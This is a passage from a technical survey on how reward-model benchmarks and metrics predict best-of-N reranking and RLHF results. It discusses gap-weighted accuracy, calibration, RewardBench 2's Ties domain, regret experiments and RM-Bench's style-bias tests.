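The simplest way to get a gold gap is to rate both responses and subtract, but ratings are poorly calibrated. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that annotators who agree on which response is better may still give inconsistent scores.

Another option is to ask annotators how strong each preference is. Meta did this in 2023 for Llama 2, using four levels of strength. Qin, Feng and Yang had GPT-4 choose among four similar levels, from "distinctly superior" to "negligibly better/unsure" (*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, 2024). The evaluator must still turn the levels into numbers, and the labels don't determine which numbers are right. Weights of 0, 1, 2 and 3 make the strongest level count three times as much as the second-weakest,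 while weights of 0, 1, 3 and 9 make it count nine times as much.

Chittepu and colleagues instead propose asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger, such as whether A is better than B by more than C is better than D. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers strength from indirect signals, such as how long annotators take to choose. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, but some people are faster overall, so the method compares times only within groups, such as the choices of a single annotator. In simulations, reward models trained this way matched the standard method with 61 to 83% of the data. Both approaches show which gaps are larger, but not by how much, so an evaluator can't use the results directly as weights.

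Ordinary pairwise votes contain some information about the size of the gap, because people agree more often when the gap is large. But votes quickly become less informative as the gap grows. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator picks the worse response about once in 150 comparisons when the gap is 5 and about once in 22,000 when it is 10, so telling these two gaps apart would take hundreds of votes on the same pair. Sriraman and Block note that, in general, the number of comparisons needed to learn accurate Bradley-Terry scores grows exponentially with the largest reward. Large gaps are therefore the hardest to estimate from votes, even though gap-weighted metrics give them the most weight.

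### How noise enters the weights

Noise in the gold rewards pulls gap-weighted accuracy towards 50%. If the noise is random and unrelated to the reward model's choices, it cancels out on average in the measured gain from reranking, but it inflates the measured mean gap. Since $2A_{\text{gap}}-1$ is the gain divided by half the mean gap, it shrinks towards zero.

If quality and rating error are both normal and contribute equally to the measured differences, the measured average gap is 1.41 times the true one. A true gap-weighted accuracy of 90% would then be measured as 78%. The shrinkage factor is the same for every reward model tested on the same pairs, so it doesn't change their expected order. An evaluator can also report the average gain, which this kind of noise doesn't bias.

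A few badly wrong ratings can do much more damage in a small test. In the ten-pair example, suppose a rating error makes the worse response in one small-gap pair look 2.0 points better than the other. A reward model that actually orders all ten pairs correctly would then score 90% in plain accuracy and 70% in gap-weighted accuracy. Selecting pairs for their large measured gaps makes this worse, because unusually large gaps tend to include large errors. If true quality and rating error contribute equally to the measured gaps, pairs with a measured gap of 4 have an average true gap of only 2.

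Gap weighting can also reward errors that the rater and the reward model share. If both overrate long answers, the metric counts the reward model's mistakes as correct choices and gives extra credit for those where the rater's scores are far apart. This is a particular risk when the gold reward comes from another reward model or a generative judge.

Unequal weights also reduce the effective number of test pairs. A standard approximation of this number is $(\sum_i\Delta_i)^2/\sum_i\Delta_i^2$, which assumes that errors are equally likely at every gap. The ten pairs in the example count as only about 2.9 equally weighted pairs, because two of them account for 83% of the total weight. With normally distributed gold rewards, the loss is smaller, and 1,000 pairs count as about 640.

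### Measuring the reward model's own margins

Raw reward margins can't be compared across reward models because the models' scores have no common unit. A margin of 4 is small for a model whose scores have a standard deviation of 8, but a margin of 1 is large for a model with a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing each margin by its model's standard deviation gives 0.5 and 2, which are at least in the same unit. Converting scores to ranks, as Malik and colleagues did, also removes the problem but discards the sizes of the margins.

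Calibration gives the margin an absolute meaning. The Bradley-Terry model converts the margin into a preference probability, and *calibration error* is the average distance between that probability and the true one. If people prefer one response to another 73% of the time, a margin of 1 is calibrated. If the developer doubles all the scores, the margin becomes 2 and the implied probability rises to 88%, which is an error of 15 percentage points.

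But doubling the scores changes neither the winner of best-of-N reranking nor GRPO's advantages, which are divided by the group's standard deviation. Under the usual objective with a KL penalty, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient $\beta$. A high calibration error may therefore reflect only the scale of the scores, which a developer can correct by dividing all margins by a constant fitted on separate test pairs. Any errors that remain are more informative, because they show that the reward model is too confident about some kinds of pairs compared with others.

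Kaufmann and colleagues propose a metric that ignores scale, the *Pearson distance correlation* (PDC). For random pairs of responses, it correlates the absolute gold gap with the absolute reward margin:

$$\text{PDC} = \mathrm{Corr}\big(|g - g'|,\; |r - r'|\big).$$

PDC is 1 if larger gold gaps always come with proportionally larger reward margins, and 0 if the two are uncorrelated. By design, it doesn't depend on which response the reward model prefers, so a model that exactly reverses the gold rewards would get a perfect PDC. It's therefore meaningful only alongside an accuracy metric.

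| Metric | What it needs from the gold reward | Effect of doubling all scores | Result if the reward model reverses every gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | Order | None | 0% |
| Gap-weighted accuracy | Order and gap | None | 0% |
| Calibration error | Preference probabilities | Changes | High |
| PDC | Gap | None | 1 |

The size of reward margins matters in policy training, where Razin and colleagues found that the variance of the scores also affects the results. But a larger margin isn't automatically better. Qin and colleagues compared the raw margins of several reward models and associated larger average margins with a better ability to distinguish responses. They also interpreted the clustering of margins near zero as a lack of confidence, because GPT-4's strength labels were more spread out. But the labels and the margins have different units, so their spreads aren't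 directly comparable. A training loss that penalizes narrow margins will also tend to widen them, whether or not the reward model has become better at judging responses.

Qin and colleagues' training experiments are a more useful measure of how much margins can add. Using GPT-4's strength labels as margins in the loss raised accuracy from 64.26% to 65.56% on the pairs GPT-4 had labelled, and from 60.77% to 61.68% on the test set of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. These gains are small, although the researchers call the improvement substantial.

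They also tried a method that needs no strength labels. It computes the average reward margin in each training batch and adds it to the loss for pairs whose margin is below that average. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of five models and six datasets, by an average of 1.0 point. The largest gain was 6.3 points, for the smallest model, Pythia-410M, on Anthropic's data. Llama-7B-chat gained only 0.3 points on the same data.

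Qin and colleagues then used four reward models to rerank up to 256 responses. On responses from the smaller of two policies, the win rate peaked at N = 64 with Pythia-410M as the reward model and at N = 8 with the more accurate Pythia-2.8B. So neither a reward model's size nor its accuracy predicted how many candidates it could rerank before the win rate fell. They didn't examine whether a reward model's average margin predicts its reranking results.

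### Several right answers in RewardBench 2

The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 tests reward margins without needing a common scale. Its 102 prompts have many equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one correct answer to another. Writing $c$ for correct and $w$ for wrong answers, the two conditions are

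$$\min r(c) > \max r(w) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min r(c) - \max r(w) \;>\; \max r(c) - \min r(c).$$

The Ties score is a weighted combination of the two results. Any reward model that meets the second condition also meets the first, so a model that meets only the first gets partial credit. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores or multiplying them by a positive number changes neither result.

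Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.5, "blue" 2.2 and the wrong answer "brown" 1.0. The gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the wrong one is 1.2, and the spread among the correct answers is 0.8, so the model meets both conditions. If "red" gets 5.0 instead, every correct answer still scores above the wrong one, but the spread grows to 2.8 and the model fails the second condition.

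This failure can matter in GRPO. With the first set of scores, the advantages are 1.12, 0.44, 0.03 and −1.60, so all three correct answers become more likely. With the second set, they are 1.60, −0.12, −0.33 and −1.15, so "green" and "blue" become less likely even though both are correct, and the policy's answers become less varied. Pairwise accuracy, best-of-k accuracy and gap-weighted accuracy are all perfect in both cases.

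Ties scores can differ considerably from overall results. The overall leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 81.2 on Ties, while the judge LMUnit-llama3.1-70b scores 90.6. Larger models seem to do better on Ties. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the 8B and 70B versions of Tulu 3 on the same two preference datasets, and the 70B model scored 83.1 on Ties while the 8B model scored 60.6. This difference accounts for nearly all of the 70B model's 4-point lead in overall score, because its gains and losses in the other five domains almost cancel out.

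Malik and colleagues found that Ties scores correlated less with best-of-16 results than scores in most other domains did. They suggest the reason is that none of their downstream tasks tests this skill. Reranking uses only the top response, so it couldn't measure the value of the second condition, and policy training would be a better test.

### Indirect evidence on downstream results

No published study appears to have tested gap-weighted accuracy directly against reranking or reinforcement learning results. Wen and colleagues came close with an experiment that varied the ranks of the chosen and rejected responses, but this changed which pairs were in the test rather than how much each pair counted.

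Zhou and colleagues tested a related idea on RMB's helpfulness data by weighting items by confidence. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2-72B-Instruct each compared every pair ten times, and the pair's confidence was the share of verdicts that matched the more common one. Pairs with small rating gaps were more likely to have low confidence. Agreement among human annotators was 66% on pairs with confidence below 0.7 and 79% on pairs with confidence above 0.9. But the weighted scores correlated no better with best-of-5 reranking results than the unweighted ones did.

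This is weak evidence against gap weighting, because the confidence weights barely changed the order of the reward models. Among the eight scalar models, the rankings by weighted and unweighted best-of-k accuracy differ only in swapping two models whose unweighted scores are 0.1 points apart, so a rank correlation with reranking results could hardly have improved. Confidence also levels off as the gap grows. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it is 95% at a gap of 3 and 99.8% at a gap of 6, so this doubling of the gap adds almost no weight. RMB had also already excluded the pairs with the largest rating gaps.

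Chittepu and colleagues provide some evidence for weighting. They trained language models with variants of DPO, in which the policy's probabilities imply a reward for each response. Two variants learned from labels marking which of two preferences is stronger. One used every preference equally often, while the other drew them at random, so strong preferences appeared more often. The first variant had the highest accuracy on the test pairs, about 8 points above the nearest baseline, but it gained accuracy on weak preferences at the expense of strong ones. The second was less accurate overall, but its reward margins tracked the gold gaps better and it wrote better responses.

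Gap-weighted accuracy should detect this pattern, since the more accurate model did worse where the gaps were large. But in DPO the same network ranks and writes the responses, so changing the training pairs can affect its writing directly. To isolate the effect of misranking pairs with large gaps, a study would need separate reward models with similar plain accuracy but mistakes on pairs with different gold gaps. It would then use each one to rerank the same policy's responses or to train that policy.

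## Comparing the formats on the same responses

To compare two metrics fairly, a researcher has to compute both on the same prompts and responses and use both to predict the same outcome. Wen and colleagues computed nine metrics on the same lists of five responses and checked how well each predicted regret. Testing five responses per prompt instead of two improved the predictions slightly, and the choice of metric made even less difference.

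### Ten reward models, each in turn the gold standard

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models that differ only in their share of flipped training labels. Each started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also the policy, and was trained on about 112,000 preference examples from eight public datasets. The training sets with more flipped labels include all the flips from those with fewer, so a set with 5% flipped labels and one with 20% would disagree on 15% of the examples.

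Each model serves in turn as the gold reward, which gives 90 pairs of a gold model and a proxy. These pairs require only ten optimized policies, because every reward model can score the policy optimized with any other. For best-of-N, the policy generated 1,280 responses to each of 2,733 RewardBench prompts. For PPO, the team set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing in the objective kept the policy near its starting point.

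The formal definition of regret compares a policy with the best possible policy at the same KL distance, which nobody can compute. Wen and colleagues therefore use the *normalised drop ratio* (NDR):

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{copy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies come from optimizing against the copy and the gold model with identical settings. If the average gold reward rises from 1.0 to 3.0 with the gold model but only to 2.5 with the copy, the NDR is 0.75, meaning that the copy yields three quarters of the gold model's gain. A negative NDR means that optimizing against the copy made the policy worse.

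The NDR can't exceed 1 under best-of-N, because the gold model always picks the best response in the pool, but it can under PPO, where training with a copy may happen to work better than training with the gold model. The ratio is also unstable when training with the gold model raises the gold reward only slightly. If the rise is only 0.2, a chance fluctuation of 0.1 in the copy's result changes the NDR by 0.5. The PPO results do contain more extreme values than the best-of-N results.

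Accuracy here is the share of RewardBench pairs on which the copy and the gold model score the same response higher. As mentioned earlier, its Spearman correlation with regret was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. When the nine copies' policies were ranked, the most accurate copy's policy had an average reciprocal rank of 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for a copy picked at random. Accuracy is therefore useful for choosing a copy, but the most accurate copy often doesn't give the best policy.

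Accuracy also stays the same if the gold model and the copy swap roles, while the NDR can change a lot. Accuracy measures how much two reward models disagree, but not which is easier to exploit.

### Five responses instead of two

For the main comparison, the team drew five responses per prompt and computed each metric against the gold model's scores. The baseline was accuracy with two responses per prompt. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each metric with the NDR. The ± figures show how much the correlation varied over 64 test sets with the same prompts but newly drawn responses.

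| Metric | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Accuracy, five responses | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.664 ± 0.015 | 0.680 ± 0.019 |
| Pearson correlation of the scores | 0.663 ± 0.012 | 0.685 ± 0.016 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| MRR | 0.650 ± 0.018 | 0.675 ± 0.022 |
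| NDCG | 0.655 ± 0.032 | 0.658 ± 0.039 |
| Chatterjee's xi | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |

Going from two responses to five raises accuracy's correlation with best-of-N results by 0.021 and with PPO results by 0.029. Replacing accuracy with one of the seven ranking and selection metrics adds another 0.007 and 0.006 on average. Xi adds the most, 0.021 and 0.017, but these gains are about the size of the error bars, and the chance selection of responses in a single test set could raise or lower the correlation by as much. Calibration error hardly predicts the outcome.

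Kendall's tau shows how little the small differences mean. Tau is only a rescaled accuracy, so the two should have identical correlations with the NDR, but in the table tau's are higher by 0.009 and 0.015. The difference must come from the treatment of ties or some other detail of the calculation, and it is larger than most of the other differences between five-response accuracy and its alternatives.

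More responses probably help mainly by reducing noise. With two responses per prompt, each prompt gives one pair, and an accuracy of 80% measured on 2,733 pairs has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is enough to put two similar copies in the wrong order. Five responses give ten overlapping pairs per prompt, and the spread across test sets falls from 0.039 to 0.015 for best-of-N. But the correlation levelled off when Wen and colleagues enlarged the test sets further, so the remaining error is not due only to having too few responses.

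The most surprising result is that best-of-5 predicts the NDR for pools of 1,280 hardly better than five-response accuracy does, even though it measures reranking directly and is essentially the NDR for a pool of five. Rare errors among the highest scores could explain this. If one response in a thousand gets an undeserved top score, such a response appears in 0.5% of pools of five but in 72% of pools of 1,280.

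### Equal numbers of responses and equal budgets

The comparison so far gives lists an advantage, because five responses per prompt make a larger test set than two. Wen and colleagues therefore fixed the total number of responses and varied the number per prompt. Test sets with more responses per prompt generally predicted regret better than those with more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. Using more responses per prompt also helped with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy.

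This test still gives lists an advantage if labels cost money, because lists contain more pairs that someone has to label. A test builder can divide 5,000 responses into 2,500 pairs, with two responses per prompt, or into 1,000 lists of five, which contain 10,000 pairs.

In a second test, the team fixed the number of annotator comparisons. Simulated annotators, whose errors followed the Bradley-Terry model, sorted the responses into rankings. Under best-of-N, longer lists still predicted better for the same budget, but with a small budget the benefit quickly shrank as the lists grew. Under PPO, longer lists had no significant advantage. In their conference slides, Wen and colleagues leave out the PPO exception and recommend more responses per prompt under a fixed budget.

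The smaller benefit is to be expected, because sorting a list takes several comparisons. A budget of 2,400 comparisons covers 2,400 separate pairs. Merge sort needs at most eight comparisons to rank five responses, so the same budget covers at least 300 lists, or 3,000 pairs. Lists then provide about 1.25 times as many pairs as separate comparisons do, down from four times as many. The extra pairs also carry less information, because they share responses.

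### The choice of responses matters more than the formula

The original RewardBench pairs predicted best-of-N results better than any five-response metric, with a correlation of 0.753 compared with 0.677 for xi. Their lead over newly drawn pairs (0.635) is three times the spread across test sets, so it probably isn't due to luck in drawing responses. A more likely explanation is that RewardBench's builders looked for pairs with a clear difference in quality, while two random responses are often about equally good. For PPO, however, the original pairs had a correlation of only 0.610, lower than that of the newly drawn pairs.

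The results also depended on which model wrote the responses. The team collected responses from four language models, built a separate test set for each model, and measured ordinary pairwise accuracy on each set.

| Source of the test responses | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (the policy) | 0.644 ± 0.038 | 0.648 ± 0.047 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 ± 0.042 | 0.580 ± 0.037 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 ± 0.030 | 0.603 ± 0.039 |
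| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 ± 0.035 | 0.527 ± 0.036 |
| Original RewardBench pairs | 0.753 | 0.610 |

The policy's own responses predicted PPO results best and best-of-N results worst. The second result is odd because best-of-N chooses only among those responses. For PPO, the four models differ by up to 0.12, while the ranking and selection metrics differ by at most 0.03.

To find out which pairs are most informative, Wen and colleagues sorted many responses to each prompt by gold reward and split them into bins by rank. They built test sets with the chosen response from one bin and the rejected response from another. Best-of-N results were easiest to predict when the chosen response came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from near the bottom. PPO results were easiest to predict from pairs with one response near the top and one in the middle.

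The team's explanation is that PPO optimizes harder. A policy trained without a KL penalty soon produces mostly high-ranking responses, so the reward model has to distinguish good responses from very good ones. This is plausible for PPO but less convincing for best-of-N, because the winner among 1,280 responses scores in the top 0.1% and errors near the top should matter there too. NDCG, which emphasizes the top of the list, also had the lowest PPO correlation of all the five-response metrics except calibration error.

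Even so, the experiment suggests that choosing pairs from the right part of the quality range would improve an ordinary pairwise test. This may save little work, since the test builder must first rank many responses to know where each one falls in that range.

Test prompts should also resemble the prompts the developer will use the reward model on. For best-of-N, regret on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths prompts, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on the other four categories. Under PPO, matching the category didn't help in the same way, and the correlation between maths accuracy and maths regret was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during training. When they had GPT-4o rephrase some of the test prompts, the best-of-N correlation changed little, but the PPO correlation fell steadily as the share of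 rephrased prompts rose.

### How far the results generalize

The PPO correlations may be too unstable to rank the metrics by. Wen and colleagues repeated the accuracy test at several KL penalties in a follow-up with the same reward models.

| KL penalty | Spearman correlation of accuracy with NDR | Reciprocal rank of the most accurate copy's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| 0.01 | 0.501 | 0.495 |
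| 0.05 | 0.669 | 0.396 |
| 0.10 | 0.627 | 0.375 |

The first row uses the same penalty as the main experiment, but the correlation is 0.484 instead of 0.610. The paper doesn't explain this drop, which is four times the largest difference between the ranking and selection metrics under PPO. Most developers use a KL penalty, and a moderate one makes accuracy better at ordering the copies overall but worse at finding the best one. At a penalty of 0.10, choosing the most accurate copy is only slightly better than picking one at random (0.31).

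The error bars cover only the choice of test responses, not the choice of reward models. The 90 pairs come from ten reward models and ten PPO policies, so one unusual training run affects 18 of them. The correlations appear to be averages over the ten gold models, with each gold model's correlation calculated from nine copies. A single Spearman correlation of 0.67 from nine points has a standard error of about 0.23. Even if the ten correlations were independent, their average would have a standard error of about 0.07, more than twice the largest gap between the ranking and selection metrics. Part of this error cancels when two metrics score the same reward models, but the published averages aren't enough to calculate how much.

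Label flipping also gives the alternatives little chance to show an advantage over pairwise accuracy. Because the flips overlap, the ten reward models differ mainly in how noisy they are. If reward models differ only in the amount of random noise in their scores, every sensible format ranks them in the same order, as in the normal noise model. Reward models used in practice can have more specific faults, such as a bias toward long answers or a few extremely high scores. A best-of-k or gap-weighted metric might detect those faults better, and this experiment could easily miss that advantage.

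Wen and colleagues also tried two other ways of making reward models differ, both with best-of-N only. One set of reward models used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the other used increasingly large portions of the training data. Accuracy predicted regret much less well in the second set, possibly because those reward models were too similar to one another. They did not repeat the comparison of metrics on either set.

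The gold model in the main experiment was also no more capable than its copies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that researchers generally choose a much larger gold model, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for the reward model to capture fully. All ten reward models share a base with the policy, and Malik and colleagues found that a shared lineage affects RLHF results. Holding this factor fixed makes the comparison cleaner but less like a developer's choice among reward models from different families.

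### Comparisons with existing reward models

In their 2025 study of overoptimization, Kim and colleagues compared two formats on the same maths solutions, using 14 publicly available reward models. In the all-or-nothing format, a model passes an item only if it scores every correct solution above every wrong one. The other format averages the results of the same pairwise comparisons. The table shows the squared correlation ($r^2$) between each score and the degree of overoptimization under best-of-N, with answer correctness as the gold reward.

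| Solutions per problem | Format | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as policy | Llama-3-8B-Instruct as policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 9 wrong | All-or-nothing | 0.936 | 0.804 |
| 1 correct, 9 wrong | Average of pairs | 0.854 | 0.637 |
| 3 correct, 3 wrong | All-or-nothing | 0.943 | 0.841 |
| 3 correct, 3 wrong | Average of pairs | 0.892 | 0.711 |

The all-or-nothing format wins all four comparisons, whether or not a strong reward model supplies the gold reward. The differences between formats are much larger than those between Wen and colleagues' metrics, perhaps because the 14 reward models have more varied faults. Some score a whole solution, while others score each step.

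However, $r^2$ measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Best-of-10 accuracy rises along a curve as pairwise accuracy improves, so two formats could rank the 14 models identically and still have different $r^2$ values. Comparing rank correlations would show how much of the advantage remains when only the models' order counts.

Kim and colleagues report that all-or-nothing scores also correlate strongly with best-of-64 results but less strongly with PPO results. They suggest that PPO depends more on a stable training signal than on a strictly correct ranking. Of their 16 test designs, one had an $r^2$ close to 0.9 for overoptimization but only 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO. But they could run PPO with at most ten reward models per policy, and with ten models, an $r^2$ of 0.83 has a 95% interval from about 0.44 to 0.96. The case against all-or-nothing scoring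 for PPO is therefore weak.

How an evaluator groups responses can matter as much as the formula. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a generative judge on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all responses, but at only 0.27 within a prompt. Using the scores to pick a response for each prompt achieved 21% of the possible gain, meaning the gain from perfect picks. Under the normal noise model, this share equals the correlation, so the within-prompt correlation is a much better estimate of it than the overall one. Ties probably explain part of the remaining gap, because the judge gave both responses the same rating in 67% of pairs. In a separate best-of-2 test, asking the judge to compare the responses directly raised its share of the possible gain from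 21% to 61%.

For reinforcement learning, Shang and colleagues compared ordinary accuracy with a version that forgives errors unlikely to harm training. An item has one chosen response $y^+$ and one or more rejected responses $y_k^-$. It passes if

$$\max_k r(x,y_k^-) < \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\; \bar V(x)\big\},$$

where $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of the policy's own responses to the prompt. Training generally makes responses with below-average scores less likely, so the order of two such responses matters little. If the policy averages 1.0, a reward model that gives the chosen response 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5 fails the ordinary test but passes this one. If the rejected response gets 1.5, the model fails both. The rule can be too lenient, since it also forgives a below-average score for an excellent response that training ought to reinforce.

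Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as the gold reward. The modified accuracy usually predicted the rise in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. A further variant that gave more weight to responses the policy was likely to write did not consistently help. All the Spearman correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, the standard error of a Spearman correlation between two unrelated measures is 0.29, so even 0.4 would not be clearly different from zero.

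The choice of test responses mattered here too. All versions of accuracy were computed mainly on examples from the policy's training set, and switching to RewardBench 2 made the predictions much worse.

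## Which benchmark scores predict reranking results

Published benchmarks differ in their prompts, responses and scoring all at once, so a benchmark that predicts reranking well may do so because of its content rather than its format. Several teams have checked their own benchmarks against best-of-N reranking and mostly report good correlations. But much of the correlation can come from distinguishing broken reward models from working ones. Among decent reward models, some pairwise benchmarks have predicted reranking at least as well as RewardBench 2, which uses groups of four responses.

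Reranking results should be easier to predict than reinforcement learning results, because reranking depends only on how the reward model orders responses. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, but Razin and colleagues prove that it can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. The formula used to compute a benchmark score seems to matter little. In a controlled comparison by Wen and colleagues, the best alternative to plain accuracy raised the correlation with best-of-N results by only about 0.02 on the same responses. If two benchmarks' correlations differ by much more than that, the cause is probably something other than the formula.

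### RewardBench 2 and 113 reward models

RewardBench 2 reports the largest check. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing tests. These were GSM8K and MATH for maths, HumanEval+ for coding, Big-Bench Hard for reasoning, PopQA for factual questions, IFEval for instruction following and AlpacaEval 2 for general requests. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt, and the team graded each pick as if it were Tulu's only answer. Across the 113 reward models, the average grade had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

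Of the six domains, factuality correlated most strongly with the average grade. Maths scores predicted results on the two maths tests and on coding especially well. Focus and Ties scores were weaker predictors. IFEval and PopQA were harder to predict than the other tests, but their results also correlated less with those of the other tests, so the benchmark is not the only reason.

The correlation of 0.87 comes from 113 reward models, so its sampling error is small. If the models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.82 to 0.91. The choice of models to compare matters more, because the 113 cover a wide range of scores, and a wide range raises the correlation. In a developer's shortlist of good candidates, the benchmark scores might be only half as spread out. If the scatter around the trend line stayed the same, the correlation would then fall to 0.66.

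### A benchmark for cultural awareness

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check on CARB, a more specialized benchmark. Its 8,576 items test commonsense knowledge, values, safety and idioms across ten cultures, each in its own language. As in RewardBench 2, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. The wrong responses came from language models given reference material that didn't match the culture in the question.

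The reranking check used 20 reward models, N = 16, four policies and three tests of cultural knowledge. GPT-4o graded the selected answers from 1 to 10 on two of the tests, BLEnD and OMGEval. The third, INCLUDE, has definite answers. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the reward models' rankings on CARB and in reranking.

| Policy | BLEnD | OMGEval | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b-it | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
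| aya-expanse-8b | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The average correlation is 0.66, but it varies widely with the policy. On BLEnD, the same 20 reward models and the same benchmark give a correlation of 0.78 with one policy and 0.34 with another. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 20 models has a standard error of 0.23, so 0.34 could easily be due to chance.

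Zhang and colleagues compared CARB with M-RewardBench, a machine translation of the original RewardBench pairs. M-RewardBench's published correlations with the same twelve sets of results range from 0.02 to 0.41 and average 0.27. They conclude that it is insufficient for predicting cultural performance. Since CARB also has four responses per item instead of two, a reader might take the result as evidence for best-of-k testing.

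The published numbers don't support either conclusion very well. Reranking results don't depend on the benchmark, so they should be the same in both comparisons, but the paper's two tables list different results. With gemma-2-9b-it on BLEnD, for example, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranks second in one table and twelfth in the other. The paper's worked explanation of how to read the results matches the CARB table. Using that table's reranking results for both benchmarks raises the average correlation for M-RewardBench from 0.27 to 0.49.

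Most of the remaining gap comes from two reward models. Of the 20 models, M-RewardBench ranks INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B sixteenth and LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 last, below two much smaller models from the OpenAssistant project. These placements may be errors, because both models do well on RewardBench 2, where INF-ORM scores 76.5% and LDL-Reward scores 72.5%. Without these two models, the average correlation, recalculated from published ranks, is 0.65 for M-RewardBench and 0.67 for CARB. Both models may really fail on translated text, but CARB's advantage, and any advantage of its format, is far less certain than the original figures suggest.

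### RewardMATH and RMB

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that RewardMATH scores correlate strongly with the results of optimizing against the reward models, while scores on RewardBench's maths pairs show almost no correlation.

RewardMATH has more wrong solutions per problem than those pairs, but it also removes the difference in style between human and machine solutions. Removing that difference may alone explain the improvement, because in later experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing who wrote the solutions mattered far more than adding wrong ones.

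RMB is better for testing whether the scoring method matters, because its pairs and lists draw on the same pool of rated responses. In Zhou and colleagues' check against best-of-5 reranking, described earlier, weighting items by confidence didn't improve the correlation.

### RM-Bench

A benchmark can also be harder while still using pairs. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* to test whether reward models detect small errors and whether they prefer style to substance. Its more than 1,300 prompts cover chat, safety, maths and code. GPT-4o wrote the chosen response to each prompt and about four-fifths of the rejected ones, so on most pairs a reward model can't succeed by recognizing which response came from the stronger model. An uncensored Llama model wrote the remaining rejected responses, which are harmful answers to dangerous requests.

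Each maths and code pair in RM-Bench contains one correct and one incorrect response, chosen from several GPT-4o samples using known answers and unit tests. For chat, GPT-4o inserted factual errors, and people then checked both responses. In one example about Schrödinger's cat, the wrong response replaces only the word "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct version 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

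Each response comes in three styles: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. In the chat domain, the short responses average 40 tokens and the formatted ones more than 400. Three chosen versions and three rejected versions make nine pairs per prompt, which Liu and colleagues sort into three groups:

- Easy: the chosen response has the more elaborate style.
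- Normal: both responses have the same style.
- Hard: the rejected response has the more elaborate style.

The overall score averages the three. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for a correct answer, 2 points for detail and another 2 for Markdown. The plain, detailed, and detailed Markdown versions of a correct answer score 1, 3 and 5, and those of a wrong answer score 0, 2 and 4. The reward model gets every easy and normal pair right and every hard pair wrong, for an average of 67%. How well it reranks a policy's responses depends on how much their style varies within a prompt. If they all have the same style, it reranks them perfectly. If some are more elaborate than others, it can pick a formatted wrong answer over a plain correct one.

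Real reward models show milder versions of this bias. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the first leaderboard with an average of 70.1%, scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard ones. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B had almost the same average, 70.0%, but scored 53.0% on hard pairs. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the opposite bias, with 57.5% on easy pairs and 69.4% on hard ones. The average hides these differences, so a developer whose policy produces responses of widely varying length should check the three scores separately.

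Liu and colleagues ran their own reranking check on coding and maths problems, with tulu-2-13b as the policy. Malik and colleagues ran a more useful check, scoring the same reward models on RM-Bench and several other benchmarks.

### Five benchmarks on the same 17 reward models

In an appendix, Malik and colleagues list five benchmark scores and the average best-of-16 result for each of 17 of their own reward models. The paper does not report correlations between the benchmarks and reranking for these models, but they can be calculated from the published numbers.

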